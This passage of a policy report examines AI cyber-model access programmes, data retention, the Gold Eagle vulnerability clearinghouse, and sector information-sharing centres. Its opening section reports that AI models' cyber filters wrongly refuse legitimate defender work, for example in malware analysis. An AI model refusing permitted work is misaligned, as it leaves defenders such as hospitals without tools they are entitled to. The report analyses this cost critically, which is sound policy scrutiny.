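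When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June, it chose to block too much rather than too little. Requests that triggered the cyber safeguards went to the older Claude Opus 4.8, and Anthropic product manager Dianne Penn told Axios that this would affect some legitimate security work. Anthropic later published a list of the uses that Fable 5's filters are and aren't meant to block, which helps defenders tell whether a refusal is a mistake or a deliberate restriction.

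Approved defenders can still be blocked. Anthropic warns that its filters may block permitted work in every tier, and OpenAI's safeguards can interrupt work under Daybreak Red. Neither company's guidance for applicants includes the rate of wrongful refusals. Without that rate, a hospital can't judge whether it could depend on the model during an attack. The companies would also need to break the rate down by type of work, because a low average could hide frequent refusals in malware analysis.

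Anthropic's two-day target for Defense Access, though quick for a routine application, is slow for a team already under attack. Rejected applicants can reapply after seven days, and Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that violates its policies. Defenders would be wise to apply early and keep another tool available.

### Data retention

A developer needs records of what people ask the model to do in order to monitor their conduct. Anthropic normally keeps data from Mythos models for 30 days, and the Cyber Verification Program requires by default that Anthropic staff can review requests that automated monitoring flags. LeMagIT's *Cybersécurité et IA* (2026) describes security specialists as accepting closer surveillance under this arrangement in return for models without the usual filters.

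The records may contain a bank's source code, a client's network plans or unfixed flaws. PHP's fix took ten weeks, so a record made at the start of that work and kept for 30 days would have expired while the flaw was still exploitable. A breach at the developer could expose many defenders at once. A penetration-testing firm may also have promised its clients that no outsider will keep their data.

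But if the developer keeps no data, it may never learn that a vetted user has started attacking other people. OpenAI warned in April that it might restrict its permissive models for customers with zero data retention, especially those using them through another company's platform, where OpenAI could see less about the user and their purpose.

Both companies are looking for a compromise. Anthropic already lets customers with an exemption use the programme without data retention, and plans to let eligible organisations store the records on infrastructure they control while automated monitoring runs on them. Anthropic would then hold less sensitive data, though customers would still have to trust the monitoring. OpenAI requires GPT-6 Cyber users with zero data retention to set up what it calls Private Safety Processing.

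Users also want to know what else a developer will do with their data. In late October, OpenAI began telling Daybreak Blue users that from the end of November it would use data from sessions on personal accounts to improve its models and strengthen safeguards against misuse. This would apply even to users who had opted out of sharing. Security researchers objected that OpenAI could use their work to train models that would compete with their businesses.

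Fouad Matin, a safety lead at OpenAI, told Johnson that the company had since clarified the policy. Users could still opt out of having their Daybreak data used for model training, and OpenAI would use the data it collected only to prevent abuse. Abuse prevention may be hard to keep separate from model training, because one way to prevent abuse is to train a filter on examples of real security work.

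## Executive Order 14409 and the Gold Eagle clearinghouse

Anthropic and OpenAI wrote their own rules on who counts as a defender, but the US government also wanted early access to their models and a say in who else got it. On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which provides for a voluntary arrangement for both. The order also directed the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse for software flaws, including the many that AI models now find. The clearinghouse, Gold Eagle, opened in July. Officials finished the rules for sharing models in August, but the White House had still not published them in September.

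### Which models the order covers

The arrangement applies to any "covered frontier model", meaning an AI model whose cyber capabilities pass a threshold set by the government. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directs several agencies to develop a classified test rather than defining the threshold itself. The final decision belongs to the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and protects the government's classified systems. The agencies share their assessments with developers "as appropriate".

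Secrecy prevents developers from training a model to score just below the threshold, and it protects any attack methods in the test that the NSA doesn't want to reveal. But it also prevents outsiders from checking whether the threshold makes sense, or whether the NSA treats competing companies equally. AISI, by contrast, publishes its results, so anyone can compare how Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 did on The Last Ones.

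A developer can ask the government whether a model still in development qualifies. It can then give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". The developer and the government can also choose those partners together. The order gives no criteria for choosing them beyond the general aims of promoting secure innovation and protecting critical infrastructure, so political preferences could influence the choice.

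The 30 days come before the release to partners, so the government gets the model first, selected defenders second and the public last. If open-weight models trail the best closed ones by four to seven months, as AISI estimates, a full 30 days would use up between a seventh and a quarter of that time before any partner could start work. The 30 days would add less delay if the developer also used them for its own safety tests.

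The order also directs CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered models "where appropriate", but it provides no new money for this. Budget officials only have to look for existing grants that could go to applicants developing AI tools for detecting flaws. In the exposure model above, such grants would raise the share of flaws that defenders find, but a rural hospital mostly needs help installing the fixes.

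### What the licensing disclaimer leaves open

According to Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026), the administration considered making government reviews mandatory but dropped the idea. The order states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises the government to require a licence, permit or advance clearance for a new model.

That disclaimer does not limit the government's powers under other laws. The export controls that halted access to Fable 5 and Mythos date from the same month as the order, and the administration relaxed them weeks later, according to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*. A developer can decline to share a model without breaking the order, but it knows the government has other ways to stop a release, which probably makes the arrangement less voluntary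 in practice than on paper.

### The unpublished framework

The order gave agencies 60 days, until August 1, to design the framework. The White House met that deadline but would not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would begin using it (Constantin, *The White House says its AI framework is done*, 2026). It did invite AI companies to review the document (SiliconANGLE, *White House invites AI companies to review its new AI safety framework*, 2026).

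Open-source developers were mostly absent from that preview. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, describes a coalition from the left and right that wants the White House to publish the framework. A company that has read the rules can plan its release dates and security arrangements around them, while a smaller competitor that hasn't must guess. There may be good reasons to classify the test itself, but the case for keeping the application procedure secret is less clear.

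Because of the secrecy, outsiders also cannot tell which developers have used the framework. The government and AI developers were already cooperating before it existed. Anthropic briefed CISA and CAISI before it announced Mythos Preview in April, two months before the order. Anthropic and the government now jointly vet applicants for the company's highest access tier. This resembles the order's provision on choosing partners, but Anthropic could have agreed to it separately.

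At the end of September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" with the White House. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes a four-point plan centred on independent audits and internal controls, and concludes that the United States will stick with self-regulation. Auditing a company's safety practices doesn't replace testing a particular model before release, so the commitment doesn't settle how often the government will see models early.

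### Who runs Gold Eagle

The order directs the clearinghouse to keep participants from duplicating each other's software scans (officials call this "deconfliction"), to find flaws and confirm that they are real, and to coordinate the repair of those flaws and the distribution of patches.

The White House announced Gold Eagle on July 14, promising patching "at a speed and scale never seen before" (*White House Launches Gold Eagle Initiative for Unprecedented Cybersecurity Vulnerability Coordination*, 2026). Officials said the clearinghouse had already begun receiving and ranking flaws, but the announcement gives no numbers. Gold Eagle also searches for flaws itself. A White House official told reporters it would use closed models, including Mythos, according to CyberScoop's *White House details ‘Gold Eagle’ clearinghouse for AI cyber threats*.

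The Treasury manages the clearinghouse, with help from CISA and the Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War. But at launch the administration did not specify which agency would run daily operations, how it would protect sensitive data or how Gold Eagle would fit with CISA's existing programmes, as SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) points out. Gold Eagle also cannot make a company fix a flaw. Two weeks after the launch, the administration still had not explained how companies could take part, according to K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026).

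On August 14, CISA described Gold Eagle more modestly, in a fact sheet quoted by Cybersecurity Dive, as "a software capability" for taking in AI-assisted reports, confirming them and removing duplicates. That would still be useful, but it is much less than patching the nation's software at unprecedented speed.

Putting the Treasury in charge has some logic, because large banks were among the first companies to use Mythos. Critics would have preferred CISA. Alex Stamos told Cybersecurity Dive that Congress had given CISA this role and that the government should restaff the agency and rebuild its relationships with industry. Katie Moussouris, who runs the vulnerability disclosure firm Luta Security, said that researchers and software makers had spent decades building trust with CERT/CC and had working relationships with CISA, while the Treasury had neither the mission nor the relationships.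 CISA replied in its fact sheet that it was helping to run the clearinghouse.

### How a report reaches the maker

Gold Eagle was designed around the Vulnerability Information and Coordination Environment (VINCE), a website that CERT/CC opened in 2020 with CISA's sponsorship. Anyone can report a flaw there, even anonymously, according to Steptoe's *Gold Eagle AI-powered vulnerability coordination and remediation platform takes flight*.

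On CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Reporting Form*, the reporter names the product and version, describes the flaw, and explains what access an attacker would need and what the attacker would gain. The reporter can also attach a working exploit and list the tools used to find the flaw. CERT/CC passes the reporter's contact details to the product's maker unless the reporter objects.

The reporter then receives a tracking number by email. CERT/CC's *Submitting a case* explains that the report stays pending until a coordinator accepts it, and that the coordinator may ask questions first.

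Gold Eagle's software is meant to speed up this stage. Paul Ruggiero of the Software Engineering Institute, the part of Carnegie Mellon University that houses CERT/CC, told Cybersecurity Dive that VINCE would use automation and AI to analyse and rank reports before CERT/CC received them. The ranking should reflect danger rather than order of arrival. CISA's instructions to federal agencies suggest how danger might be judged, as they favour fixing flaws according to demonstrable risk and how easily an attacker could exploit them. *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, describes those instructions and quotes CISA's acting director, Nick Andersen, calling for "ruthless prioritization".

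If the coordinator accepts the report, it becomes a case in a shared online space where the reporter, the maker and any other affected companies can all read the same messages. CERT/CC adopted this design because relaying messages between several makers through a coordinator slows everyone down. The maker prepares a fix, and a public advisory follows.

CISA's guidance leaves some doubt about which reports belong in Gold Eagle. CISA advises people to keep using VINCE for "traditional" disclosure, but Gold Eagle also receives its reports through VINCE. A researcher who found a flaw with a little help from an AI model may not know whether their report counts as traditional.

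On September 17, CISA launched a replacement platform, VINCE-NT, which it hosts and manages itself. *New CISA-hosted VINCE-NT system revealed for coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (French, 2026) reports that CISA planned to move active cases to it within weeks. Old cases remain on the original site, and people can still contact CERT/CC there. But since November 17, anyone who wants CISA to act on a report has had to use VINCE-NT. The new platform also uses a more standard format to record which products a flaw affects. This should make it easier for a hospital's software to match an advisory to its equipment.

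### One flaw, three reports

PHP's maintainers could compare Calif's and OpenAI's reports of the memory fault by hand, but the maintainers of a widely used library might receive dozens of reports of the same flaw.

Suppose a bank, a cloud company and an AI developer scan the same open-source image library in the same week, and each reports the same flaw to Gold Eagle. This hypothetical example fills in steps that officials have described only in outline.

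The bank reports that the library crashes when it opens a damaged image. The cloud company supplies an exploit that uses a similar image to run an attacker's code. The AI developer points to a faulty line in the source code and suggests a replacement. The three reports use different words and severity ratings, so a simple text search might not connect them.

To confirm the flaw, Gold Eagle opens the bank's picture and runs the cloud company's exploit on a clean copy of the library. Both make the library fail at the same place. Gold Eagle then applies the AI developer's replacement line and tries both attacks again. If neither works, the three reports very probably describe one flaw.

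Gold Eagle ranks the flaw by the worst effect anyone has demonstrated, which is that an attacker can run their own code. A coordinator opens a single case and invites all three reporters. The library's maintainer receives one message with the best exploit and a proposed fix, instead of three messages that would take an afternoon to compare.

Wrongly merging two reports would do more harm than missing a duplicate. If the software treats two different flaws in the same function as one, the maintainer may fix the first and close the case while the second remains unfixed. A missed duplicate only wastes some of the maintainer's time. Gold Eagle should therefore keep reports separate when it is unclear whether they describe the same flaw.

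After the maintainer publishes a fix, somebody has to find every product that contains the library. This was the hard part in 2021, when attackers exploited a flaw in Log4j, an open-source logging tool. According to CyberScoop, few makers of commercial software document the open-source code in their products, and CISA, companies and others needed months to find and repair the affected programs. Gold Eagle could be most useful here, because it can reach companies in many sectors at once. Dan Lorenc, chief executive of Chainguard, told Cybersecurity Dive that informing people about a flaw and what to do about it was "a really important role for the government".

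### What duplicates reveal

Gold Eagle should also keep the information in duplicate reports. If three defenders found the same flaw independently, an attacker with a similar model is more likely to find it too. That raises *a* for the flaw in the exposure model above, so the flaw should move up the ranking.

The amount of overlap can even indicate how many flaws remain. If one search finds n₁ flaws, another finds n₂, and *m* appear in both, a standard estimate of the total is:

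N ≈ n₁n₂/*m*

Suppose the bank finds 60 flaws in a program, the cloud company finds 50, and 20 flaws are on both lists. The estimated total is 60 × 50 / 20 = 150. Together the two companies have found 90 different flaws, so about 60 remain undiscovered.

The estimate assumes that the searches are independent and that every flaw is equally easy to find. Companies that run similar models tend to find the same flaws, which increases *m* and makes the estimate too low, so 60 is closer to a minimum.

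This creates some tension between Gold Eagle's jobs. If it prevented participants from scanning the same software, it would have no overlap to measure and would miss flaws that a second model might have caught. For the most important programs, a second search is probably worth the extra work.

### Can it handle the volume?

Gold Eagle can coordinate only the people who take part. Moussouris told Cybersecurity Dive that researchers around the world would keep scanning whatever they liked and reporting to maintainers directly. She thought a more realistic goal was to stop government agencies from duplicating each other's scans. Lorenc also expected few people to report to the clearinghouse first, though he thought they might turn to it when a flaw needed national coordination.

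Experts disagree about how much checking AI-found flaws still need. Lorenc considers the worry "a bit outdated", because companies have become better at using Mythos and similar models to separate real flaws from false ones. Luta Security maintains that people still do most of the work of confirming and fixing flaws. More than half of Anthropic's reports to Curl turned out not to be vulnerabilities, which supports Luta's view.

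Moussouris also warned that CERT/CC lacked the money for enough analysts, so reports could wait weeks or months. Removing duplicates would help but might not be enough. Suppose 600 reports arrive each month and software correctly removes a third of them as duplicates. If analysts can check 300 of the remaining 400, the backlog still grows by 100 a month. After six months, 600 reports are waiting, which is two months of work. Accurately ranking reports by danger would get the worst flaws checked sooner, but the others would wait even longer.

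The launch of VINCE-NT has shifted this problem without solving it. CISA's own team now owns the platform and manages the agency's cases, so the number of analysts at CISA matters more than it did in July. The platform automates some of the work of publishing advisories, according to *CISA Upgrades Vulnerability Reporting Platform with More Automation* (Poireault, 2026), but people will still have to settle disputes between reporters and makers.

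Moussouris urged the government to record a baseline immediately, because otherwise "nobody will ever know if this helped". Neither the July launch statement nor the September coverage of VINCE-NT by French and Poireault contains figures for flaws received, duplicates removed or patches installed. CISA lists better case metrics among the new platform's features, so it should be able to produce at least the figures for flaws and duplicates. Installed patches would be harder to count, because users rarely tell anyone when they update. That figure would also be the most useful, since early access can increase exposure when users install too few fixes.

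### What a bank risks by reporting

Banks depend on cloud providers, financial technology firms and other software suppliers, as Consumer Finance Monitor's *White House launches Gold Eagle AI cybersecurity clearinghouse* (2026) notes. A bank that scans the software it uses may therefore find flaws it cannot repair. Its contract with a supplier might also restrict whom it can tell about them.

A flaw in the bank's own software poses a different problem, because the report proves that the bank knew about the flaw on a certain date. If attackers exploit it before the bank finishes a fix, customers could use the report in a lawsuit. The bank's regulator might also ask why the repair took so long, and the Treasury houses both Gold Eagle and the office that supervises national banks.

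Shane Barney, a former security chief at a US immigration agency, told GovCIO Media & Research that the government had given little detail about how it would protect companies that voluntarily report flaws (*Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense*). He thought companies would be especially reluctant to report flaws that had no fix yet.

The government is relying on a 2015 law that protects companies when they share cybersecurity information. A White House official said in July that Gold Eagle would be "fundamentally challenged" unless Congress renewed the law before it expired on September 30. Wiley advises companies to check whether the law covers what they plan to share, and suggests that contracts with the clearinghouse could offer some protection if it doesn't.

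Anonymous reporting might help with flaws in widely used products. It would do little for a bank reporting a flaw in a program only it uses, because the program would identify the bank. Steptoe also notes that reporters must give contact details to join discussions with the maker, which is often where a good reporter is most useful.

### One store of unfixed flaws

A clearinghouse that collects reports of serious flaws before anyone has fixed them is an obvious target. Moussouris asked why attackers would break into more than a thousand software projects and companies when they could "hit the bug jackpot all in one place". Even a brief breach could be valuable to them, especially if the reports included working exploits.

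Officials told The Record that they were building a way to send details of flaws to the right people without leaks. That addresses the risk of careless or dishonest recipients more than the risk of someone breaking into the database. CISA lists safer messaging and file sharing among the improvements in VINCE-NT, but it did not respond when French asked for more information about the platform's security.

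Gold Eagle could reduce the damage by deleting exploits once the maker has confirmed a flaw and by keeping the most dangerous files on separate systems. But it would still have to hold some exploits to validate reports and recognise duplicates.

The government might also want to use the flaws itself. The United States keeps some flaws secret for its own hacking operations, and officials follow a formal process to decide which ones. Daniel (2026) argues in *After the Flood* that the large number of flaws that AI is finding requires changes to that process. The NSA is involved in both fixing and exploiting flaws, and the order directs the Treasury to consult the NSA's director when forming the clearinghouse. The order does not forbid agencies from exploiting a flaw that a company reported for repair. Foreign software makers in particular may hesitate to take part until the government publicly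 rules this out.

### Akrites and the existing channels

Several private groups are building their own coordination services. IBM and Red Hat have launched Lightwell, Chainguard has created Athena, and the Linux Foundation has created Akrites, a shared response team for open-source software.

Akrites has a narrower task than Gold Eagle, which also deals with commercial products and can use government intelligence about what attackers are planning. But a team that specialises in open-source software may be better placed to help maintainers, many of whom are volunteers. It would help most by writing and testing patches rather than mainly forwarding reports, which would add to the maintainers' work.

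Critics on oss-security, a public mailing list about open-source security, objected that Akrites duplicates existing channels. The PHP case shows that such channels can work, since the project privately sent its patch to distributors before publication without a national clearinghouse. Noah Ringler, a former AI policy lead at the Department of Homeland Security, raised a similar objection to Gold Eagle, telling Cybersecurity Dive that it was unclear why the government needed a separate clearinghouse when it could give existing ones more resources.

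Extra channels are also a security risk if each one receives details of unfixed flaws. PHP's embargo was already hard to keep with the participants it had. Lorenc hopes the services will cooperate, and expects "some flowchart about who you tell in what order". Until they agree on an order, a company that finds a flaw in an open-source library could reasonably report it to the maintainer, Akrites and Gold Eagle on the same day, creating two duplicate reports of the kind these services are supposed to remove.

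The best defence of Akrites is that the existing channels are short of people. They can get a message to a maintainer in minutes, but PHP's small security team still needed ten weeks to produce its fix. Some overlap with other channels is acceptable if Akrites brings in engineers who would not otherwise have worked on open-source software. If it relies on the same few experts, the critics are probably right.

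### Reports that skip the human check

Anthropic helps defenders through a Defender Advantage Fund and runs OSS Scanner, which can send unchecked findings directly to maintainers. Sending them directly avoids the queue that Moussouris fears at the clearinghouse, and it means maintainers don't have to send details of an unfixed flaw through a government database.

But if the findings were as unreliable as the ones curl received, a project that got 100 of them would spend time on about 56 that were not vulnerabilities. Projects choose whether to join, so maintainers can at least decide how much of this work to accept.

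OSS Scanner and Gold Eagle could also find the same flaw without anyone noticing the overlap. SC Media reported in July that Anthropic was expected to take part in the clearinghouse. If the company registered OSS Scanner's findings there, Gold Eagle could recognise a later report from a bank as a duplicate. But the clearinghouse would then hold thousands more unfixed flaws, many of them unconfirmed.

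## Sector information-sharing centres and the planned AI centre

Gold Eagle collects flaws that makers have not yet fixed. Once attacks begin, a bank or hospital often learns of them from its information sharing and analysis centre (ISAC), a membership body that circulates threat intelligence within its sector. The United States has had ISACs since 1999, and the evidence on how much they help is mixed. The Trump administration proposed one for AI in July 2025, but it does not appear to have opened by early December 2026. Congress has repeatedly extended the law that protects companies when they share threat information, but only for short periods.

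### How a warning travels

In May 1998 President Clinton signed Presidential Decision Directive 63, which encouraged companies to set up a centre that would gather reports of attacks, remove sensitive details and pass on useful information. One model for the centre was the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency. The directive described a single centre but left the design to industry, and sectors built their own centres. Financial firms opened the first, FS-ISAC, in 1999.

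Most ISACs are non-profits. They charge annual fees, usually higher for larger members, and employ analysts who check and summarise what members send in. Members can often report anonymously, because a bank, for example, might otherwise keep quiet about an attack to avoid alarming its customers.

Reports carry a label from the Traffic Light Protocol, which tells recipients how far they may pass the information on. FIRST, an international association of security response teams, maintains the current version:

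| Label | Who may see the information |
|---|---|
| RED | Only the individuals who receive it |
| AMBER+STRICT | People in the recipient's organisation who need to know |
| AMBER | The same people, plus clients who need to know |
| GREEN | The wider security community, but not the public |
| CLEAR | Anyone |

The sender chooses the label, and a recipient who wants to share the information more widely than it allows has to ask the sender first. The labels have no legal force, so they depend on trust and on each centre's membership rules.

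Suppose a criminal gang gets into a bank's network through an email attachment. The bank's security team finds a program on an employee's computer that keeps contacting an unfamiliar domain. An analyst removes everything that would identify the bank or the employee, then sends FS-ISAC the domain, the attachment's fingerprint and a description of the email, all labelled AMBER.

FS-ISAC's analysts check the domain before sharing it, because blocking a domain that also hosts legitimate services could cut members off from their suppliers. FS-ISAC then sends the report to the other members without the bank's name. The indicators are in STIX, a standard format that many members' systems can load automatically. A second bank searches its logs, finds a laptop that contacted the domain the day before and disconnects it. The laptop had also contacted another suspicious domain, which the second bank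 reports so that the first can search for it too.

Under the AMBER label, the banks can warn clients who need to know, but FS-ISAC can't warn hospitals. If the first bank agrees to change the label to GREEN, FS-ISAC can send the report to other centres. *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information*, by the technology industry's centre, IT-ISAC, describes regular exchange of this kind through the National Council of ISACs.

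### Why members hold back

The first bank gained from its report only because the second bank replied. Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn studied this problem in *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security* (2003). In their economic model, each firm spends on security until another dollar would prevent less than a dollar of losses. Other firms' information makes that spending more effective, so a firm can reach the same level of security for less money. Firms that share therefore spend less, and their security improves only if the better information outweighs the lower spending.

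The model also predicts free-riding, because each firm does best by using other firms' reports without sending its own. In an invented example with 50 banks, preparing a report costs a bank $2,000 in staff time and saves each of the other 49 banks $500. If every bank sends one report, each saves $24,500 from the others' reports and comes out $22,500 ahead. A bank that stays silent while the others report gains the full $24,500. If all 50 banks reason this way, no reports are sent and no bank gains anything.

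Gordon and colleagues concluded that sharing arrangements need to give members some incentive to contribute. The Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of mostly security companies, requires its members to submit a minimum amount of intelligence. Most ISACs can't easily copy that rule, because a small member may go months without seeing an attack worth reporting.

Gal-Or and Ghose reach a more hopeful conclusion in *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information* (2005). In their model, sharing information and spending on security can reinforce each other, so a centre that persuades members to share may also lead them to invest more in security. Which model fits a sector better depends on how its firms compete, and neither is much help in judging whether the shared information is any good.

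### What measurements show

*A Different Cup of TI?* (Bouwman and colleagues, 2020) compared the threat indicators sold by two leading vendors and found almost no overlap, either between the vendors or with four large free lists. Even for 22 attacker groups that both vendors tracked, the average overlap was between 2.5% and 4%. When both vendors listed the same indicator, one listed it about a month after the other on average.

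Low overlap is a reason to share, since each vendor sees attacks that the other misses. It also suggests that both miss a lot. The formula that estimates undiscovered flaws from duplicate reports can roughly estimate how much. If two lists each contain 1,000 indicators for one group and have 30 in common, the estimated total is 1,000 × 1,000 / 30, or about 33,000, of which the two lists together contain only 1,970. The true total is probably lower, because vendors watch different customers and so their lists overlap less than two random samples would. But even if the estimate were four times too high, the lists would contain less than a quarter of the indicators.

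Bouwman and colleagues also interviewed 14 security professionals who used paid intelligence. The professionals worried less about gaps in coverage than about their analysts' time. A centre that sends its members every indicator it can find may therefore help them less than one that sends a few relevant warnings.

In a later study, *Helping Hands* (2022), Bouwman and colleagues measured what volunteers could add by following the COVID-19 Cyber Threat Coalition, which had more than 4,000 members and published a free list of malicious web domains. The coalition mostly repackaged what the security industry already knew, and at most 3.6% of the domains on its list related to the pandemic. But when the coalition listed those pandemic domains, existing detection services had flagged only 25% of them, compared with 58% of the whole list. The volunteers contributed most when they concentrated on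 a new threat that established services were not yet tracking well, which mildly supports specialised centres, including one for AI.

Reviews of the US government's own system, Automated Indicator Sharing, are more discouraging. CISA runs the system, which lets companies and agencies exchange indicators by computer for free. In 2020 the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) found that more organisations had joined but information quality had not improved much, partly because few of them contributed anything. Many indicators lacked the context defenders need to decide what to do. A second review, in 2024, found that the number of indicators shared had fallen by 93% between 2020 and 2022. Participation was at its lowest since 2017, and one major federal contributor had stopped sharing over security concerns.

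The Internet Governance Project, a research group at Georgia Tech, takes this record as a warning against new government clearinghouses. Its *Defending Cyberspace* (2026) argues that government-run clearinghouses fail to deliver timely information that companies can act on. That criticism applies less to ISACs, whose analysts add context and know their sector. The automated system attracted few contributors even though it was free, so cost is evidently only part of the problem.

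### Cuts to the state and local centre

The Multi-State ISAC (MS-ISAC), run by the non-profit Center for Internet Security, serves state, local, tribal and territorial governments. For about two decades, federal money let them join for free. In March 2025 CISA cut about $10 million a year from its support for MS-ISAC and a sister centre for election offices. The rest of the federal funding ended on September 30, 2025, and MS-ISAC began charging its members.

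A town that cannot afford the fee stops receiving warnings, and the remaining members lose the town's reports. Criminals often try the same attack on many local governments, so an early report from a small town could protect a much larger city. The town would consider only its own benefit when deciding whether the fee was worthwhile, so the benefit to others gives the federal government a good reason to pay for small members.

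In September 2026 the Center for Internet Security announced a trial with OpenAI. SC Media's *Center for Internet Security partners with OpenAI for AI cybersecurity pilot* (2026) reports that state and local governments will use OpenAI's technology to find flaws and decide which risks to deal with first. This could help governments with few security staff. The technology does not replace MS-ISAC, because examining one county's network does not reveal attacks on other counties.

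### The 2015 Act

Companies that share threat information might be sued by customers over their data, and those that exchange it with competitors could be suspected of breaking antitrust law. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies from both risks when they share threat indicators with each other or with the federal government. They must first remove any personal information that they know is unrelated to the threat. The Act also limits how regulators can use what companies share, which partly addresses banks' fear that their supervisors will use the information against them.

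Congress wrote the Act to last ten years, and it expired on September 30, 2025. A funding bill revived it until January 30, 2026, according to the Washington think tank FDD (2026). A further extension carried it to September 30, 2026. Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026) reports two lapses. The second probably came at the end of January, since the next extension was still pending in a House package on February 1.

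Congress kept the Act from lapsing again on September 30, 2026, by extending it to December 11 in another stopgap funding bill, as DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*. In early December the Act is still in force but is due to expire within days.

Few people in Congress oppose the Act itself. Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) describes two bipartisan Senate bills that would extend it to 2035, and a similar House bill that passed committee unanimously. But Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate committee responsible for the Act, has blocked any long renewal. He wants an amendment to stop officials from pressing social media companies to restrict speech. Gary Peters, the committee's senior Democrat, accuses him of confusing the Act, known as CISA 2015, with the agency CISA, which Paul has criticised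 for trying to influence what social media companies removed. *Companies warn cyber threat sharing could suffer without new legal protections* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that 35 industry groups pressed Congress in November to extend the protections.

If companies needed these protections to share, the lapses should have reduced sharing. Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, told Roll Call that he had not seen "too much change", though the uncertainty may have discouraged organisations from starting to share or sharing more. The Internet Governance Project goes further and calls the legal obstacles a myth, because US antitrust authorities have said for more than 20 years that legitimate sharing of this kind is lawful.

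Daniel's account only weakly supports that view. The lapses were short, companies could reasonably expect Congress to renew the Act, and the Alliance's members had already committed to sharing. The protection probably matters more to a company whose lawyers have never approved a report. Daniel also sees gaps in the Act and would like it to mention distillation attacks, in which someone trains a model on the outputs of a competitor's model to copy its abilities.

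Staff cuts may have done more damage than the lapses. Daniel told Roll Call that a lack of federal money and staff had led CISA to issue fewer alerts and the National Institute of Standards and Technology to add detail to only some of the vulnerabilities in its database.

### From CIPAC to ANCHOR-CI

Companies also share information with the government in meetings. US law normally requires federal advisory committees to meet in public, which would be a poor setting for discussing weak points in the power grid. From 2006, the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council (CIPAC) provided an exemption that let councils of companies from each sector meet officials in private, at short notice and without keeping public records.

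Kristi Noem, then secretary of homeland security, abolished CIPAC in March 2025. The administration gave little explanation beyond complaining that CIPAC was not flexible enough. The oil and gas sector stopped giving the government its cyber working group's findings, according to FDD's *Washington Aims To Get Cyber Collaboration Back on Track* (2026), and representatives of several industries said their sectors no longer discussed some sensitive issues with officials. These are clearer signs of harm than anything Daniel saw when the 2015 Act lapsed. A frank discussion of a pipeline's weaknesses could embarrass the company or help an attacker, whereas a file fingerprint reveals little about the company that reports it.

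On July 1, 2026, DHS established a replacement, the Alliance of National Councils for Homeland Operational Resilience – Critical Infrastructure (ANCHOR-CI). It keeps the single-sector councils and adds councils for cross-sector problems, for industries that span several sectors, and for regions. A former CISA official argues in CyberScoop's *ANCHOR-CI could fix 20 years of broken government-industry collaboration* that the cross-sector councils matter most, because a flaw in one cloud service can affect hospitals, pipelines and banks at once.

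Under CIPAC, each industry chose its own representatives. CISA's director now approves members and can remove them. The change could let CISA assemble a group quickly and bring in companies that an established council had kept out. But a company may speak less freely if the agency chooses the other members, so FDD wants CISA to publish its criteria and explain its choices.

FDD says that ANCHOR-CI restores the old legal protections, while Smart Cities Dive reports that CIPAC's liability protections are missing. They seem to be referring to different protections. ANCHOR-CI restores the exemption from the rules on open meetings, but this does not stop anyone from suing a company over what it reveals. Nor does it exempt the records from freedom-of-information requests, according to the former official. Errol Weiss, chief security officer at the health sector's ISAC, told Smart Cities Dive that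 the government still had to address the legal risks that keep companies from discussing sensitive incidents. ANCHOR-CI also has to be renewed every two years, which worried a director at the water sector's centre.

### Contracts in Japan

The Initiative for Cyber Security Information Sharing Partnership of Japan (J-CSIP), which Japan set up in 2011, depends on contracts. Each member company signs a confidentiality agreement with the Information-technology Promotion Agency, a public body. A manufacturer that receives a suspicious email sends it to the agency, which analyses it and removes details that would identify the company. The agency then asks the manufacturer to approve the edited report before any other member sees it.

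These agreements don't expire when a legislature misses a deadline, and the approval step lets a company control what others learn. But waiting for approval can delay an urgent warning. A contract with the agency also can't protect a company from legal claims by customers who never signed it, whereas the American Act can while it is in force.

### The proposed AI-ISAC

The US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended that DHS create an AI-ISAC to share information about AI security threats across critical sectors. It would be the first ISAC for a technology. According to Cybersecurity Dive, it would probably help AI companies compare threats and brief the government, which could then warn operators about problems such as autonomous malware or flaws in AI models.

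Nick Andersen of CISA told reporters in February 2026 that the plan for the AI centre was still a "pre-decisional memo" with several options and no timeline, according to Nextgov/FCW's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says*. Other bodies, including Gold Eagle, have since taken on parts of the work.

On November 12, a White House AI task force discussed how to encourage banks, energy companies and emergency services to report AI-powered attacks, according to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026). That overlaps with what an AI-ISAC would do. CISA has been absent from public discussion of the task force, and experts told Geller that the group could struggle to work with infrastructure operators without CISA (*As the White House touts its AI task force*, 2026).

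IT-ISAC thinks the existing centres should handle AI threats. It points out that AI is one of many tools attackers use, and that nobody has set up an ISAC for phishing or custom malware. A bank that receives a fraudulent email needs to know what to block, whether or not a model wrote the text. The existing centres already discuss AI threats and know how to adapt warnings to their members. The government can already send them any intelligence it has about AI-driven attacks. IT-ISAC has an interest in avoiding a competitor for members and government attention, but its argument holds up well for ordinary attacks that happen to involve AI.

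DHS may also lack the staff for a new centre. Cybersecurity Dive warned when the plan came out that layoffs at CISA could make an AI-ISAC harder to manage. The money might do more good at MS-ISAC, which already has members and analysts.

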